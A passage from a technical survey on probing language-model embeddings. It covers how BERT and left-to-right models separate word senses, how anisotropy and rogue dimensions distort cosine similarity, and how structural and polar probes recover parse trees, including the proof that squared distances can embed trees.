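If context determines where the embedding lies, each occurrence should move towards the wrong centroid, and on average this happened at every layer. In the final layer, the average ratio fell from 1.43 to 1.28, and the share of occurrences closer to the wrong centroid rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. The pattern was similar after the trained sense probe, where this share rose from 2.27% to 7.31%. Joining a random sentence instead left the ratios unchanged.

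That control rules out the possibility that a longer sentence, a new position for the word or the unfamiliar join disturbed the embedding, because adding a random sentence introduces the same changes. It also rules out an explanation based on how the centroids were computed. Each centroid included the occurrence under test, in its original sentence, so for a rare sense almost any change to the sentence might have moved the embedding away from its centroid. Random sentences had no such effect, so this cannot explain the result. Including the tested occurrence does, however, make the 2.43% too low as an estimate for new text.

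The experiment does not show which part of the added sentence was responsible. That sentence contained both a second occurrence of the word and other words suited to its other sense, and attention may have mixed in information from either or both. One could separate these by adding a sentence that repeats the word in the same sense, or one on the other sense's topic that omits the word. Random neighbours did not change the ratios, so Coenen and colleagues went too far in concluding that words absorb meaning "indiscriminately" from their neighbours. A reader would not confuse the two uses of "went" when the sentences are joined, and BERT's embedding also stayed nearer the right centroid in more than nine cases out of ten.

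The experiment shows that context affects the embedding, not that the embedding's position affects the model's predictions.

### Separate clusters or a continuum

Some senses of a word are more closely related than others, though dictionaries number them all as separate items. The "bark" of a dog and the "bark" of a tree are homonyms, which share a spelling but have unrelated meanings. "Chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat are related senses, an example of polysemy. If embeddings reflect meaning as people understand it, related senses should be closer together than unrelated ones.

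Nair and colleagues tested this with 32 words. Students arranged each word's WordNet senses on a screen, placing related senses close together, and the researchers compared the average arrangement with the cosine distances between BERT's sense centroids. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.565, compared with 0.062 for random arrangements. Both people and BERT placed unrelated meanings further apart than related senses. Some of the mismatch may come from the task, since nobody can place four senses at equal distances from one another on a flat screen.

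Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, collected similarity ratings for pairs of short sentences about 28 nouns, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.89 for two uses of the same sense, 0.73 for related senses and 0.17 for unrelated meanings. Ratings for related senses varied considerably from pair to pair. The corresponding cosine similarities in BERT-large were about 0.88, 0.84 and 0.64, which follow the same order but span a much narrower range.

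Across all pairs, BERT-large's similarities had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings. An earlier, smaller study by the same researchers had found only 0.21 with BERT-base. They attribute the difference to several changes, including the addition of homonyms. Pairs with clearly unrelated meanings widen the range of ratings and make a high correlation easier to get, so the 0.69 overstates how well BERT orders the finer distinctions. When Haber and Poesio grouped the embeddings automatically, the results were good for animals and their meat, and for meals as food or as events, but consistently wrong for drinks and their containers, as when "beer" stands for a glass of beer.

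In *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) controlled the sentences more tightly. Their dataset has four sentences for each of 112 words, usually differing by only one word, as in "He saw a fruit bat", "a furry bat", "a wooden bat" and "a baseball bat". The rank correlation between BERT's cosine distances and people's ratings of relatedness was −0.58 (negative because a large distance goes with low relatedness). On average, one participant's ratings correlated at 0.79 with those of the rest.

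They also compared how well the distances and simple labels accounted for people's average ratings. The distances from BERT and ELMo together accounted for 37% of the variation. Two labels, whether two uses had the same sense and whether the word's meanings were related, accounted for 66%. People rated uses of the same sense as more alike, and unrelated meanings as less alike, than the distances indicated. Their judgements were more categorical than the distances, but the distances explained some variation that the labels did not.

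Unlike Nair and colleagues, Trott and Bergen found no reliable difference in distance between unrelated meanings and related senses. They suggest that this is because Nair and colleagues used natural sentences, which offer more clues than the single word that changes between their own sentences. Nair and colleagues may also have been helped by averaging many occurrences of each sense into a centroid, which smooths out the peculiarities of each sentence. The studies also used different words. Haber and Poesio wrote their own sentences too but did find the difference, and they chose closely related senses, such as the newspaper as an object and as an organisation. They point out that many of Trott and Bergen's related senses are metaphorical, and that people's ratings of those cover almost the whole scale. The results may therefore differ more because the studies chose different kinds of related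 senses than because of anything in BERT.

Experts are also uncertain about the boundaries between senses. On the hard items that Philippov and colleagues had reviewed, the three lexicographers' agreement was 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging WordNet's finest distinctions raised both their agreement and the models' accuracy, which reached 98.7% on the full test. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when six open language models judged whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. One model distinguished a social "club" from a club as a decision-making body, but the human label treated both as the same sense. Giving the models a list of possible senses raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 81.0% on broad distinctions and from 67.7% to 71.9% on fine ones. Some of this gain may come from the extra information in the definitions,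 but human reviewers found that many errors came from the models making finer distinctions than the annotators had.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) argues more directly against a fixed set of sense vectors. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" have few senses but appear in a great variety of sentences, and their embeddings were among those that varied most with context. If BERT gave each word one vector per sense, these words would have few distinct embeddings. Ethayarajh also found that, for an average word, a single direction accounted for less than 5% of the variation in its embeddings, after a correction for similarity shared by all words.

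This does not rule out clusters, since a wide cluster can still be separate from its neighbours. On the available evidence, unrelated meanings often form separate groups in BERT, while related senses tend to overlap or blend gradually into one another.

### Senses in left-to-right models

Haber and Poesio wanted to include GPT-2, but it embeds each word using only that word and the ones before it. Their sentences began with phrases like "The newspaper", so the noun's embedding was identical in every sentence. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, avoided this by using only the nouns from Trott and Bergen's dataset, where the clue to the noun's sense comes before it, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They tested Pythia, a family of left-to-right models of different sizes trained on the same text.

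In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, cosine distances explained 15% of the variation in people's ratings. They explained 52% with 410 million parameters and 60% with 6.9 billion, close to the human benchmark of 64%. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best-fitting layer in each model, but they still show that a left-to-right model can separate senses well if the clue comes early enough. The smallest model reached most of its final performance after about 1.4% of training, around when two attention heads in the third layer began to attend strongly from the noun to the word before it.

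The choice of layer matters more in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 than it seemed to in BERT. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) follows ambiguous words through every layer of these models, using pairs such as a river "bank" and a "bank" for deposits. In all three models, the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two uses was greatest in the middle layers and shrank towards the end. The next-word predictions, however, differed most in the final layers.

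The researchers kept only pairs for which the final predictions differed, which guaranteed a large difference at the end but not the shrinking distance. The shrinking distance means that two embeddings can become more similar by cosine while their effects on the model's predictions become more different. A small difference in direction may change the output a lot if the model is sensitive to that direction. Measuring only the last layer with cosine similarity would therefore underestimate how well these models tell the senses apart.

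### How one large coordinate distorts cosine similarity

A more general problem with cosine similarity is that embeddings in these spaces tend to point in similar directions, which is known as anisotropy. If directions were spread evenly, randomly chosen words would have an average cosine similarity of about 0. Ethayarajh found averages well above 0 in nearly every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

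A raw similarity is hard to interpret without knowing the average similarity between random words in the same layer. If two occurrences of "bank" have a similarity of 0.95, they are very alike when that average is 0.1, but less alike than an average pair of random words when it is 0.99. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average, which gives 0.85 in the first case and −0.04 in the second.

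Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of the effect to a few coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another language model from 2019, one of the 768 coordinates contributed 99.6% of the average similarity between random words. In the corresponding layer of BERT-base, one coordinate contributed 88%. In word2vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed more than about a tenth.

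XLNet's final layer shows how this works. One coordinate has an average value of 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Take two embeddings in which the large coordinate is exactly 180 and the other 767 have typical values. The large coordinate adds 180² = 32,400 to each vector's squared length, and the rest together add about 460. The cosine similarity is then

- (32,400 + 460) / 32,860 = 1 if the other 767 coordinates are identical,
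- 32,400 / 32,860 ≈ 0.986 if they are at right angles,
- (32,400 − 460) / 32,860 ≈ 0.972 if they are exactly opposite.

Without the large coordinate, the three similarities would be 1, 0 and −1.

This compresses the range of similarities but keeps their order, so a rank correlation with human ratings would not change. The order can change when the large coordinate varies. Suppose that two embeddings agree on all 767 ordinary coordinates, but the large one is 180 in the first and 20 in the second. Their cosine similarity is (3,600 + 460) / (181.3 × 29.3) ≈ 0.76, which is lower than if their ordinary coordinates were opposite and the large one were 180 in both.

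Rogue dimensions vary a lot. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the single most influential coordinate from BERT's second-to-last layer, the similarities in the remaining space explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones, so most of the information about which words looked alike had come from that coordinate. The values of these coordinates correlated with a word's position in the sentence and with punctuation. Straight-line distance had the same weakness, because a coordinate that varies by tens or hundreds does not cancel out of a distance as one fixed at 180 would.

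Timkey and van Schijndel also set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that affected the predictions most, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer.

### Corrections

Subtracting the average similarity, as Ethayarajh did, corrects for similarities being too high overall but doesn't change their order. In the example, 0.76 and 0.97 would fall by the same amount, so the wrong pair would still look more alike. It is better to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average over many words and dividing by its standard deviation. If the large coordinate has an average of 180 and a standard deviation of 80, the values 180 and 20 become 0 and −2, about the same size as the other coordinates. The pair that agrees on 767 coordinates then has a similarity of about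 0.997.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that after standardising the embeddings, cosine similarity agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity, and later layers no longer seemed much worse than earlier ones. They repeated Ethayarajh's analyses with and without the rogue dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to them. A few coordinates may therefore partly explain Ethayarajh's finding that embeddings become more specific to their context in higher layers. They may also affect comparisons between layers or models that rely on raw cosine similarity, including some that use human ratings.

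Other corrections work on directions instead of single coordinates. For static embeddings, Mu and Viswanath (2018) proposed subtracting the average vector and removing the few directions along which the words vary most. Another option is to leave the vectors alone and change the measure. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that measures based on the rank order of coordinates, or on absolute instead of squared differences, do better than cosine similarity where embeddings crowd together. With ranks, a value of 180 counts only as the largest coordinate, however far it is above the next.

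None of these corrections uses sense labels, so a researcher has less freedom to produce a hoped-for pattern with them than with a trained probe. They can still discard information. If a removed direction helped to distinguish two senses, the corrected distances would understate their separation.

Clusters could also explain the high similarities. Embeddings in a cluster far from the origin all point in roughly the same direction, even if they are spread evenly around the cluster's centre. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) argues that contextual embeddings form isolated clusters and are much more evenly spread within each cluster than across the whole space. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) tested this idea by grouping embeddings with k-means and subtracting each cluster's average from its members. This made the embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa almost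 evenly spread, but not those of GPT-2. The GPT-2 result conflicts with the earlier paper, possibly because the two papers measured evenness differently.

### Is anisotropy inherent or harmful?

Ethayarajh suspected that anisotropy comes with contextualisation, because the embeddings in higher layers were nearly always more anisotropic than the input vectors. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) goes further, reporting anisotropy in models that build words from characters, in transformers trained on data other than text, and even in untrained layers. It proposes that attention is the cause. To give nearly all the weight to one word, a layer needs large dot products between queries and keys, and during training the queries and keys both drift along a shared direction that makes such products possible.

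Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the embeddings of the large Pythia models are spread evenly around the origin. Transformers therefore need not be anisotropic, though they may still strongly tend to be. This even spread may be one reason why cosine distances from the larger Pythia models matched human ratings so well in Rivière and Trott's study. Anisotropy varies widely among recent models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the static input vectors of six large models and found those of GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic set. Some models may therefore need a correction for anisotropy that would make little difference to others.

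Researchers have also proposed causes in the training data. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked word vectors during training and found that the vectors of frequent words moved less than those of rare words in two families of left-to-right models. The pattern was weak or absent in EuroBERT, a masked model. They argue that uneven word frequencies hide some of the curvature in the space, and that training mainly strengthens a few directions that are already prominent.

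Researchers also disagree about whether anisotropy is harmful. *Shrink the longest* (2025) treats an even spread as desirable, both for comparing meanings and for training, and proposes a method to restore it. Bernas and colleagues review opposing evidence that some measures of evenness are unreliable and that, in some experiments, models did better when training preserved or increased anisotropy. Concentrating information in a few directions may even help a model generalise.

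Mickus and colleagues found that a perfectly even spread of embeddings is not always compatible with clusters. If occurrences of a word cluster by sense, some directions are crowded and others empty, so a method that spreads the occurrences out evenly may remove part of the sense separation. Sense separation is therefore worth reporting both before and after correction. If it appears only in the raw similarities, it may come from a few large coordinates, or it may be real and have been removed by a strong correction.

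## Recovering parse trees with a structural probe

A parse tree relates every word in a sentence to every other, so Hewitt and Manning looked for trees in the distances between word embeddings. Their structural probe is a single matrix, fitted so that the squared distances between the transformed embeddings match the distances between the words in the parse tree.

### Fitting the matrix

Let hᵢ be the context embedding of the i-th word, a vector of m numbers (768 in BERT-base). The matrix B has k rows and m columns, so it turns hᵢ into a vector of k numbers. The probe's prediction of the tree distance between words i and j is

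(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe subtracts one embedding from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the k resulting numbers. This sum is the square of the ordinary distance between the transformed points, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖². Hewitt and Manning used the square because it worked better in practice, and Coenen and colleagues later found a mathematical reason for it. Squaring doesn't change which pairs of words are closest.

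Training looks for the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where d(i, j) is the tree distance, |s| is the number of words in sentence s, and the sums run over all training sentences and all pairs of words in each. A 40-word sentence has 64 times as many pairs as a five-word one, so without the division by |s|² long sentences would dominate.

The sentences came from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a corpus parsed by hand. Hewitt and Manning ran them through the language model, kept the model fixed, and adjusted B in small steps for up to 40 passes through the data. They then measured how well B worked on sentences it had not been fitted to.

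The probe must use the same matrix B for every sentence. With k = 64, the matrix for BERT-base contains 49,152 adjustable numbers, while a five-word sentence has only ten distances to match. A researcher who fitted a new matrix to each sentence could reproduce almost any tree, even if the model had learned no grammar.

### From distances to a tree

The table below shows distances between the words in "The old dog barked loudly". Each cell lists the true tree distance, then an invented example of the probe's prediction.

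| | old | dog | barked | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 / 1.6 | 1 / 1.2 | 2 / 2.3 | 3 / 2.9 |
| old | | 1 / 0.9 | 2 / 2.1 | 3 / 2.7 |
| dog | | | 1 / 1.7 | 2 / 1.8 |
| barked | | | | 1 / 1.1 |

The errors add up to 2.5, or 0.25 per pair. (The formula gives 0.2, because it also counts each word paired with itself, where the error is always zero.)

One might try to read the tree off by linking all pairs whose predicted distance rounds to 1. That would miss the link between "dog" and "barked", which has a prediction of 1.7, and split the sentence in two. Hewitt and Manning instead compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and link each pair unless its words are already connected:

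- "old" and "dog" (0.9): link.
- "barked" and "loudly" (1.1): link.
- "The" and "dog" (1.2): link.
- "The" and "old" (1.6): skip, because they are already connected through "dog".
- "dog" and "barked" (1.7): link, which completes the tree.

The main score for the probe is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree. All four links are correct here, so the UUAS is 100%.

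This procedure returns a tree for any set of points, even random ones, so getting a tree is not evidence of grammar. A fairly high score on an easy sentence isn't evidence either, because word order alone can be enough to get one. In "The old dog barked loudly", linking each word to the next gives The–old, old–dog, dog–barked and barked–loudly. Three of these four links are correct, for a score of 75%. The probe's tree differs only in linking "The" to "dog" instead of "old".

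UUAS depends only on which words are linked, so Hewitt and Manning also report a rank correlation that covers all distances. For each word, it compares the order of its predicted distances to the other words with the order of its true distances. The predictions put "dog" closest to "The", then "old", "barked" and "loudly", which fits the true distances of 1, 2, 2 and 3.

### Depth from vector length

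Distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning fitted another matrix to predict a word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. The predicted depth is the squared length of the transformed vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖². In the example, the squared length should be 0 for "barked", 1 for "dog" and "loudly", and 2 for "The" and "old". Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent.

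They scored this probe by how often the word with the smallest predicted depth was the root of the parse tree, and by the rank correlation between predicted and true depths.

### Results on the Penn Treebank

The first four rows of the table are baselines that should not be able to parse.

| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
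| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo input vectors, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted averages of input vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

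The chain links each word to the next, which recovers about half of the parse tree links in newspaper sentences instead of three quarters. The weighted averages mix each word's input vector with those of the other words, halving the weight with each step away. The untrained network passes ELMo's input vectors through a layer of the same kind and size as ELMo's, but with random weights.

The untrained network is the most informative comparison. Its vectors contain the words and some information about their order, but the trees the probe recovered from them were mostly chains with simple deviations. BERT-large scores 22.7 points higher. Since the probe learned from the same training trees in both cases, this margin must come from something in BERT-large's vectors that the untrained network's vectors lack.

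The depth results need a similar correction. Input vectors without context already identify the root in 54.3% of sentences, probably because the root is usually a verb and many verbs are recognisable on their own. Context raises this by about 36 points in BERT-large.

Hewitt and Manning concluded that entire syntax trees are implicitly embedded in the models' vector geometry. "Entire" here means that the vectors reflect the tree distance between every pair of words, not just the direct links. The distance correlation of 0.86 supports this. The recovered trees still contain errors. At a UUAS of 82.5%, a 20-word sentence has about three wrong links out of 19.

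Hewitt and Manning designed the probe to test whether a single linear transformation is enough to recover parse trees. They wrote that a deep neural network trained on the same embeddings would almost certainly parse better, but would not test this much stricter hypothesis. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt also showed four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close together in the transformed space, although the trees contained mistakes that no parser would make, such as linking "the" to a verb. Hewitt noted that this closeness is not the same as choosing the right verb form, because BERT had already received the verb as input.

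### Layers and dimensions

The probe works best on layers in the middle of the network, the seventh of 12 in BERT-base and the fifteenth or sixteenth of 24 in BERT-large. The accuracy of the nearest-centroid test for word senses, by contrast, kept rising through the last layer of BERT-base.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) located the peak more precisely by also fitting probes inside each layer, between the attention step and the small network that follows it. In BERT-base, the best point was halfway through the eighth layer, just after attention had mixed in information from other words.

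Hewitt and Manning varied the number of rows in B, which sets the dimension of the transformed space. The score stopped improving at 64 to 128 rows, although the embeddings have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. To their surprise, ELMo and both sizes of BERT needed about the same number of rows. As with the sense probe, a small subspace is enough for the task, but the remaining dimensions may still contain information about grammar.

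### The same matrix with a different loss

The scores also depend on the training loss. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) keeps the matrix B and changes only the loss. The new loss is the sum of the predicted distances along the true tree minus the sum for the minimum spanning tree, so it is zero when the two trees are the same.

In the example with the dog, this loss is already zero because the predicted tree is correct. It only requires linked words to be nearer than the alternatives. The structural probe's loss is still above zero, so training would continue to push the distance between "dog" and "barked" from 1.7 toward 1.

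Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the two losses on a multilingual version of BERT. The new loss gave a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had a higher distance correlation in all nine. The same embeddings can appear to contain more or less syntax depending on the loss and the metric. The structural probe's UUAS underestimates how many links a linear transformation can recover. But the higher UUAS is weaker evidence for Hewitt and Manning's specific claim, since a matrix can achieve it without matching the distances between words that are not directly linked.

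### Other languages

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) fitted structural probes to multilingual BERT in 11 languages. They used trees from Universal Dependencies, which annotates many languages under one scheme. Their untrained baseline was multilingual BERT with its input vectors unchanged and its attention layers reset to random values, which made it closer to the tested model than the 2019 baseline was. The table lists the UUAS for four of the languages and the average for all 11.

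| | Chain | Untrained model | Probe fitted to the same language | Probe fitted to the ten others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 77.8 |
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 51.3 |
| Average of 11 | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 70.4 |

The probes beat both baselines in every language. As before, the seventh and eighth of the 12 layers gave the best results, and using more than 64 to 128 dimensions did not improve them.

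More surprisingly, the last column shows that a matrix fitted without any Arabic sentences recovers 70.4% of the links in Arabic, only 2.4 points less than one fitted to Arabic itself. The model must therefore arrange sentences from different languages in partly the same way. The overlap is far from complete, since in Chinese a matrix fitted without Chinese sentences is only seven points better than a chain.

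To test whether shared word order explains such transfer, Chi and colleagues looked at French, where adjectives can come before or after the noun. Probes fitted to languages that almost always put the adjective first, such as German and English, recovered 84.3% of the links for French adjectives before the noun and 86.2% for those after it. They did just as well on the second order even though it was rare in the data used to fit them. The transfer might also come from word pieces that related languages share. The researchers could not rule this out for every pair of languages, although they found some transfer even between languages with few pieces in common.

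They also asked whether the transformed space reflects the type of a link, such as subject or object, although the probe never received this information. For each link, they subtracted the dependent's transformed vector from its head's and plotted the differences with t-SNE. The clusters largely matched the types in Universal Dependencies, across languages. Some clusters were finer than these types, with determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives. Others followed word order, with separate clusters for adjectives before and after the noun.

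The untrained model produced much less coherent clusters, often built around a single word such as "for". This control matters because t-SNE readily produces clusters. But a PCA plot of the same differences showed no clear pattern, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how well the clusters matched the types. They also said their methods cannot show whether the model uses any of this structure.

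### Link type and direction from angles

If link types correspond to directions in the embedding space, a probe can learn to identify them. The structural probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because in both sentences each noun is one link away from the verb. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) extends it into a *polar probe*, which uses distance to detect a link and the angle of the difference vector to identify the link's type and direction.

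The polar probe is still a single matrix B, but its loss has two parts. One is the structural probe's loss. The other takes two links from the training data, with difference vectors s and s′, and computes

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they do not. Training therefore makes all subject links point in the same direction, at right angles to all object links.

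The researchers then average the transformed vectors of each link type into a prototype. To classify a new link, they choose the prototype with the largest absolute cosine similarity and use the sign to determine which word is the head. Suppose the vector for "dog" minus "barked" has a cosine similarity of −0.9 with the subject prototype and 0.2 with the object prototype. The link is then a subject link, and the minus sign means the words were subtracted in the wrong order, so "barked" is the head.

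With the polar probe, two links of the same type were more similar in direction than two links of different types 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 74% with the structural probe and 80% with the original embeddings. The original embeddings probably score high because words with the same part of speech lie near each other. If nouns are in one region and determiners in another, the differences between them will point in roughly the same direction even if the embeddings don't represent the link itself. The evidence for link types is therefore the gain from 80% to 95%. A polar probe fitted to an untrained model stayed at chance.

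A stricter score counts a link only if its existence, type and direction are all correct. BERT-large reached 70.2%, Llama 2 62.9% and Mistral 60.6%, all from layer 16. The two newer models have about 20 times as many parameters as BERT-large, but they are left-to-right models, which may put them at a disadvantage. The added task did not change the UUAS.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that both probes become less accurate as linked words get farther apart, though the polar probe's accuracy falls more slowly.

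### Left-to-right and newer models

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) found that the method works almost as well on GPT-2 as on bidirectional models of similar size, even though GPT-2 reads left to right and its embedding of a word cannot depend on later words. The largest GPT-2 had a distance correlation of 0.85, the same as the much smaller BERT-base.

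They used the sentence "Even though the band left the party went on" to show how later words can correct a parse tree without changing earlier embeddings. Up to "party", the probe links "party" to "left" as its object, as most readers would. But "party" is actually the subject of the next word, "went". GPT-2 cannot move the embeddings of "left" and "party", but it can place "went" between them. The minimum spanning tree then connects "party" to "left" through "went" and drops the direct link.

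Using 64 dimensions, Vigneaux and colleagues measured a UUAS of 77.6% for the smallest GPT-2, again halfway through the eighth of 12 layers. They also tested GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters, and two newer relatives of BERT, DeBERTa and ModernBERT. GPT-J peaked much earlier relative to its depth, at the eighth of 28 layers.

In all five models, the probe's scores differed widely between types of link. The probe did best on fixed expressions and on passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was sold". It did worst on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Such clauses are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries, so rarity does not explain the difference. In BERT-base, the distances between the linked words and the variety of words that can serve as the head together accounted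 for 74% of the differences between types.

In the largest survey, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) fitted structural probes to every layer of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They first subtracted each word's input vector from its context embedding to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning. Scores usually peaked in the middle layers, and for most models in the first half of the network. One version of T5, which combines a bidirectional part with a left-to-right part, scored low in most layers but above 70% in its best one, so a test of a single layer could easily have missed the structure.

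Small differences between these studies' results mean little, because Agarwal and colleagues took their reference trees from an automatic parser, and Diego-Simón and colleagues used text from the web instead of newspaper articles. The more reliable finding is that a linear transformation recovers much of the parse tree in models with different designs and training tasks. The probe requires access to a model's embeddings, so outside researchers cannot run it on closed commercial models.

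### Attention weights

Coenen and colleagues looked for dependency links in BERT's attention weights instead of its embeddings. Attention already assigns a number to each pair of words, so it is a natural place to search. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it has 144 weights for how strongly one word attends to another. The researchers trained a linear classifier to decide from all 144 weights whether the two words are linked. A second classifier received only linked pairs and chose among 30 types of link.

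The first classifier was right 85.8% of the time. Half of its examples were linked pairs, so guessing would have scored 50%. Linked pairs are much rarer in real sentences. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, of which 19 are linked. If the classifier made errors equally often on both kinds of pair, it would find about 16 of the 19 links but also report about 24 that do not exist. The 85.8% is therefore not comparable with a UUAS of 82.5%, and it does not show that attention weights are the better source of parse trees.

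The second classifier reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with about 12% for always choosing the most common type. It identified 97% of the links between prepositions and their objects and 95% of those between determiners and nouns, but only 8% of adverbial clauses. Coenen and colleagues reported no baseline that used only word positions. Some of BERT's attention heads may attend to the next or previous word. About half of all links in English newspaper text join neighbouring words, so such heads would help the first classifier even if they had nothing to do with grammar.

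## Why squared distance fits trees, and what the fitted space looks like

Hewitt and Manning's choice of squared distances has a geometric justification that does not depend on any language model. Coenen and colleagues showed that, for any tree, points can be placed so that the squared distances between them exactly equal the tree distances. They also showed that this is impossible with ordinary distances if the tree branches.

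### The branching problem and its solution

Ordinary distances between points can equal the tree distances between words only if the tree is a simple chain. In "The old dog barked loudly", for example, "dog" is linked to "The", "old" and "barked". If ordinary distances equalled tree distances, "The" would be 1 away from "dog", "dog" 1 away from "barked", and "The" 2 away from "barked". The path through "dog" would then be no longer than the straight line from "The" to "barked", so "dog" would have to lie exactly halfway along that line. By the same reasoning, "dog" would lie halfway between "old" and "barked". But only one point has "dog" halfway between itself and "barked", so "The" and "old" would have to coincide, although their tree distance is 2. The same argument applies to every word with three or more links, in any number of dimensions.

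With squared distances, the problem disappears. Coenen and colleagues place the root at the origin and give each link a direction of its own, perpendicular to all the others. Each word then goes one unit away from the word it depends on, in the direction of their link. The example has four links, so it needs four unit steps, e₁ to e₄:

| Word | Position | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| barked | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
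| dog | e₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| loudly | e₂ | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| The | e₁ + e₃ | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| old | e₁ + e₄ | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

The vectors for "The" and "old" differ by e₃ − e₄, which has a squared length of 1 + 1 = 2. "The" and "loudly" differ by e₁ + e₃ − e₂, with a squared length of 3, and "dog" and "barked" differ by e₁, with a squared length of 1. These squared lengths equal the distances between the words in the tree. In general, the path between two words at tree distance m uses m different links, so their positions differ by m perpendicular unit steps. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance is therefore m. Coenen and colleagues call this a Pythagorean embedding. Because the root is at the origin, the squared length of each word's vector equals that word's depth in the tree.

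Embedding the parse tree of an n-word sentence exactly takes n − 1 dimensions, so the 64 dimensions at which the structural probe's scores roughly levelled off are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words.

Two is also the lowest power that works for every tree. Suppose we wanted distance to the power p to equal tree distance, with p below 2, and took a word with k dependents. If the word is at the origin, its dependents are unit vectors v₁ to vₖ, and every pair of them must satisfy ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ᵖ = 2. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

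0 ≤ ‖v₁ + … + vₖ‖² = k + Σ vᵢ·vⱼ

The sum on the right has k(k − 1) terms, one for each ordered pair, so at least one dot product must be −1/(k − 1) or higher. The squared distance for that pair is 2 − 2vᵢ·vⱼ, which is at most 2 + 2/(k − 1). The required squared distance is 2 to the power 2/p, which is greater than 2, so when k is large enough, that pair can't meet the requirement. For p = 1.5, the required squared distance is 2.52, but with five dependents, that pair's squared distance is at most 2.5.

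For p = 1.9, this argument works only if a word has at least 28 dependents, which hardly ever happens, so it does not show that a power slightly below 2 would do worse on real text. Powers above 2 can also match every tree, as follows from a result Schoenberg published in 1937, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

Ordinary distances cannot match branching trees in any model, so the advantage of squared distances is not specific to BERT. The theorem also implies that if the squared-distance law held exactly, the words of a sentence would have to form the right-angled figure described above, because two sets of points with the same distances differ only by a shift, rotation or reflection. It does not explain why learning to fill in missing words should lead BERT to arrange a sentence's words this way.

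### Random steps in many dimensions

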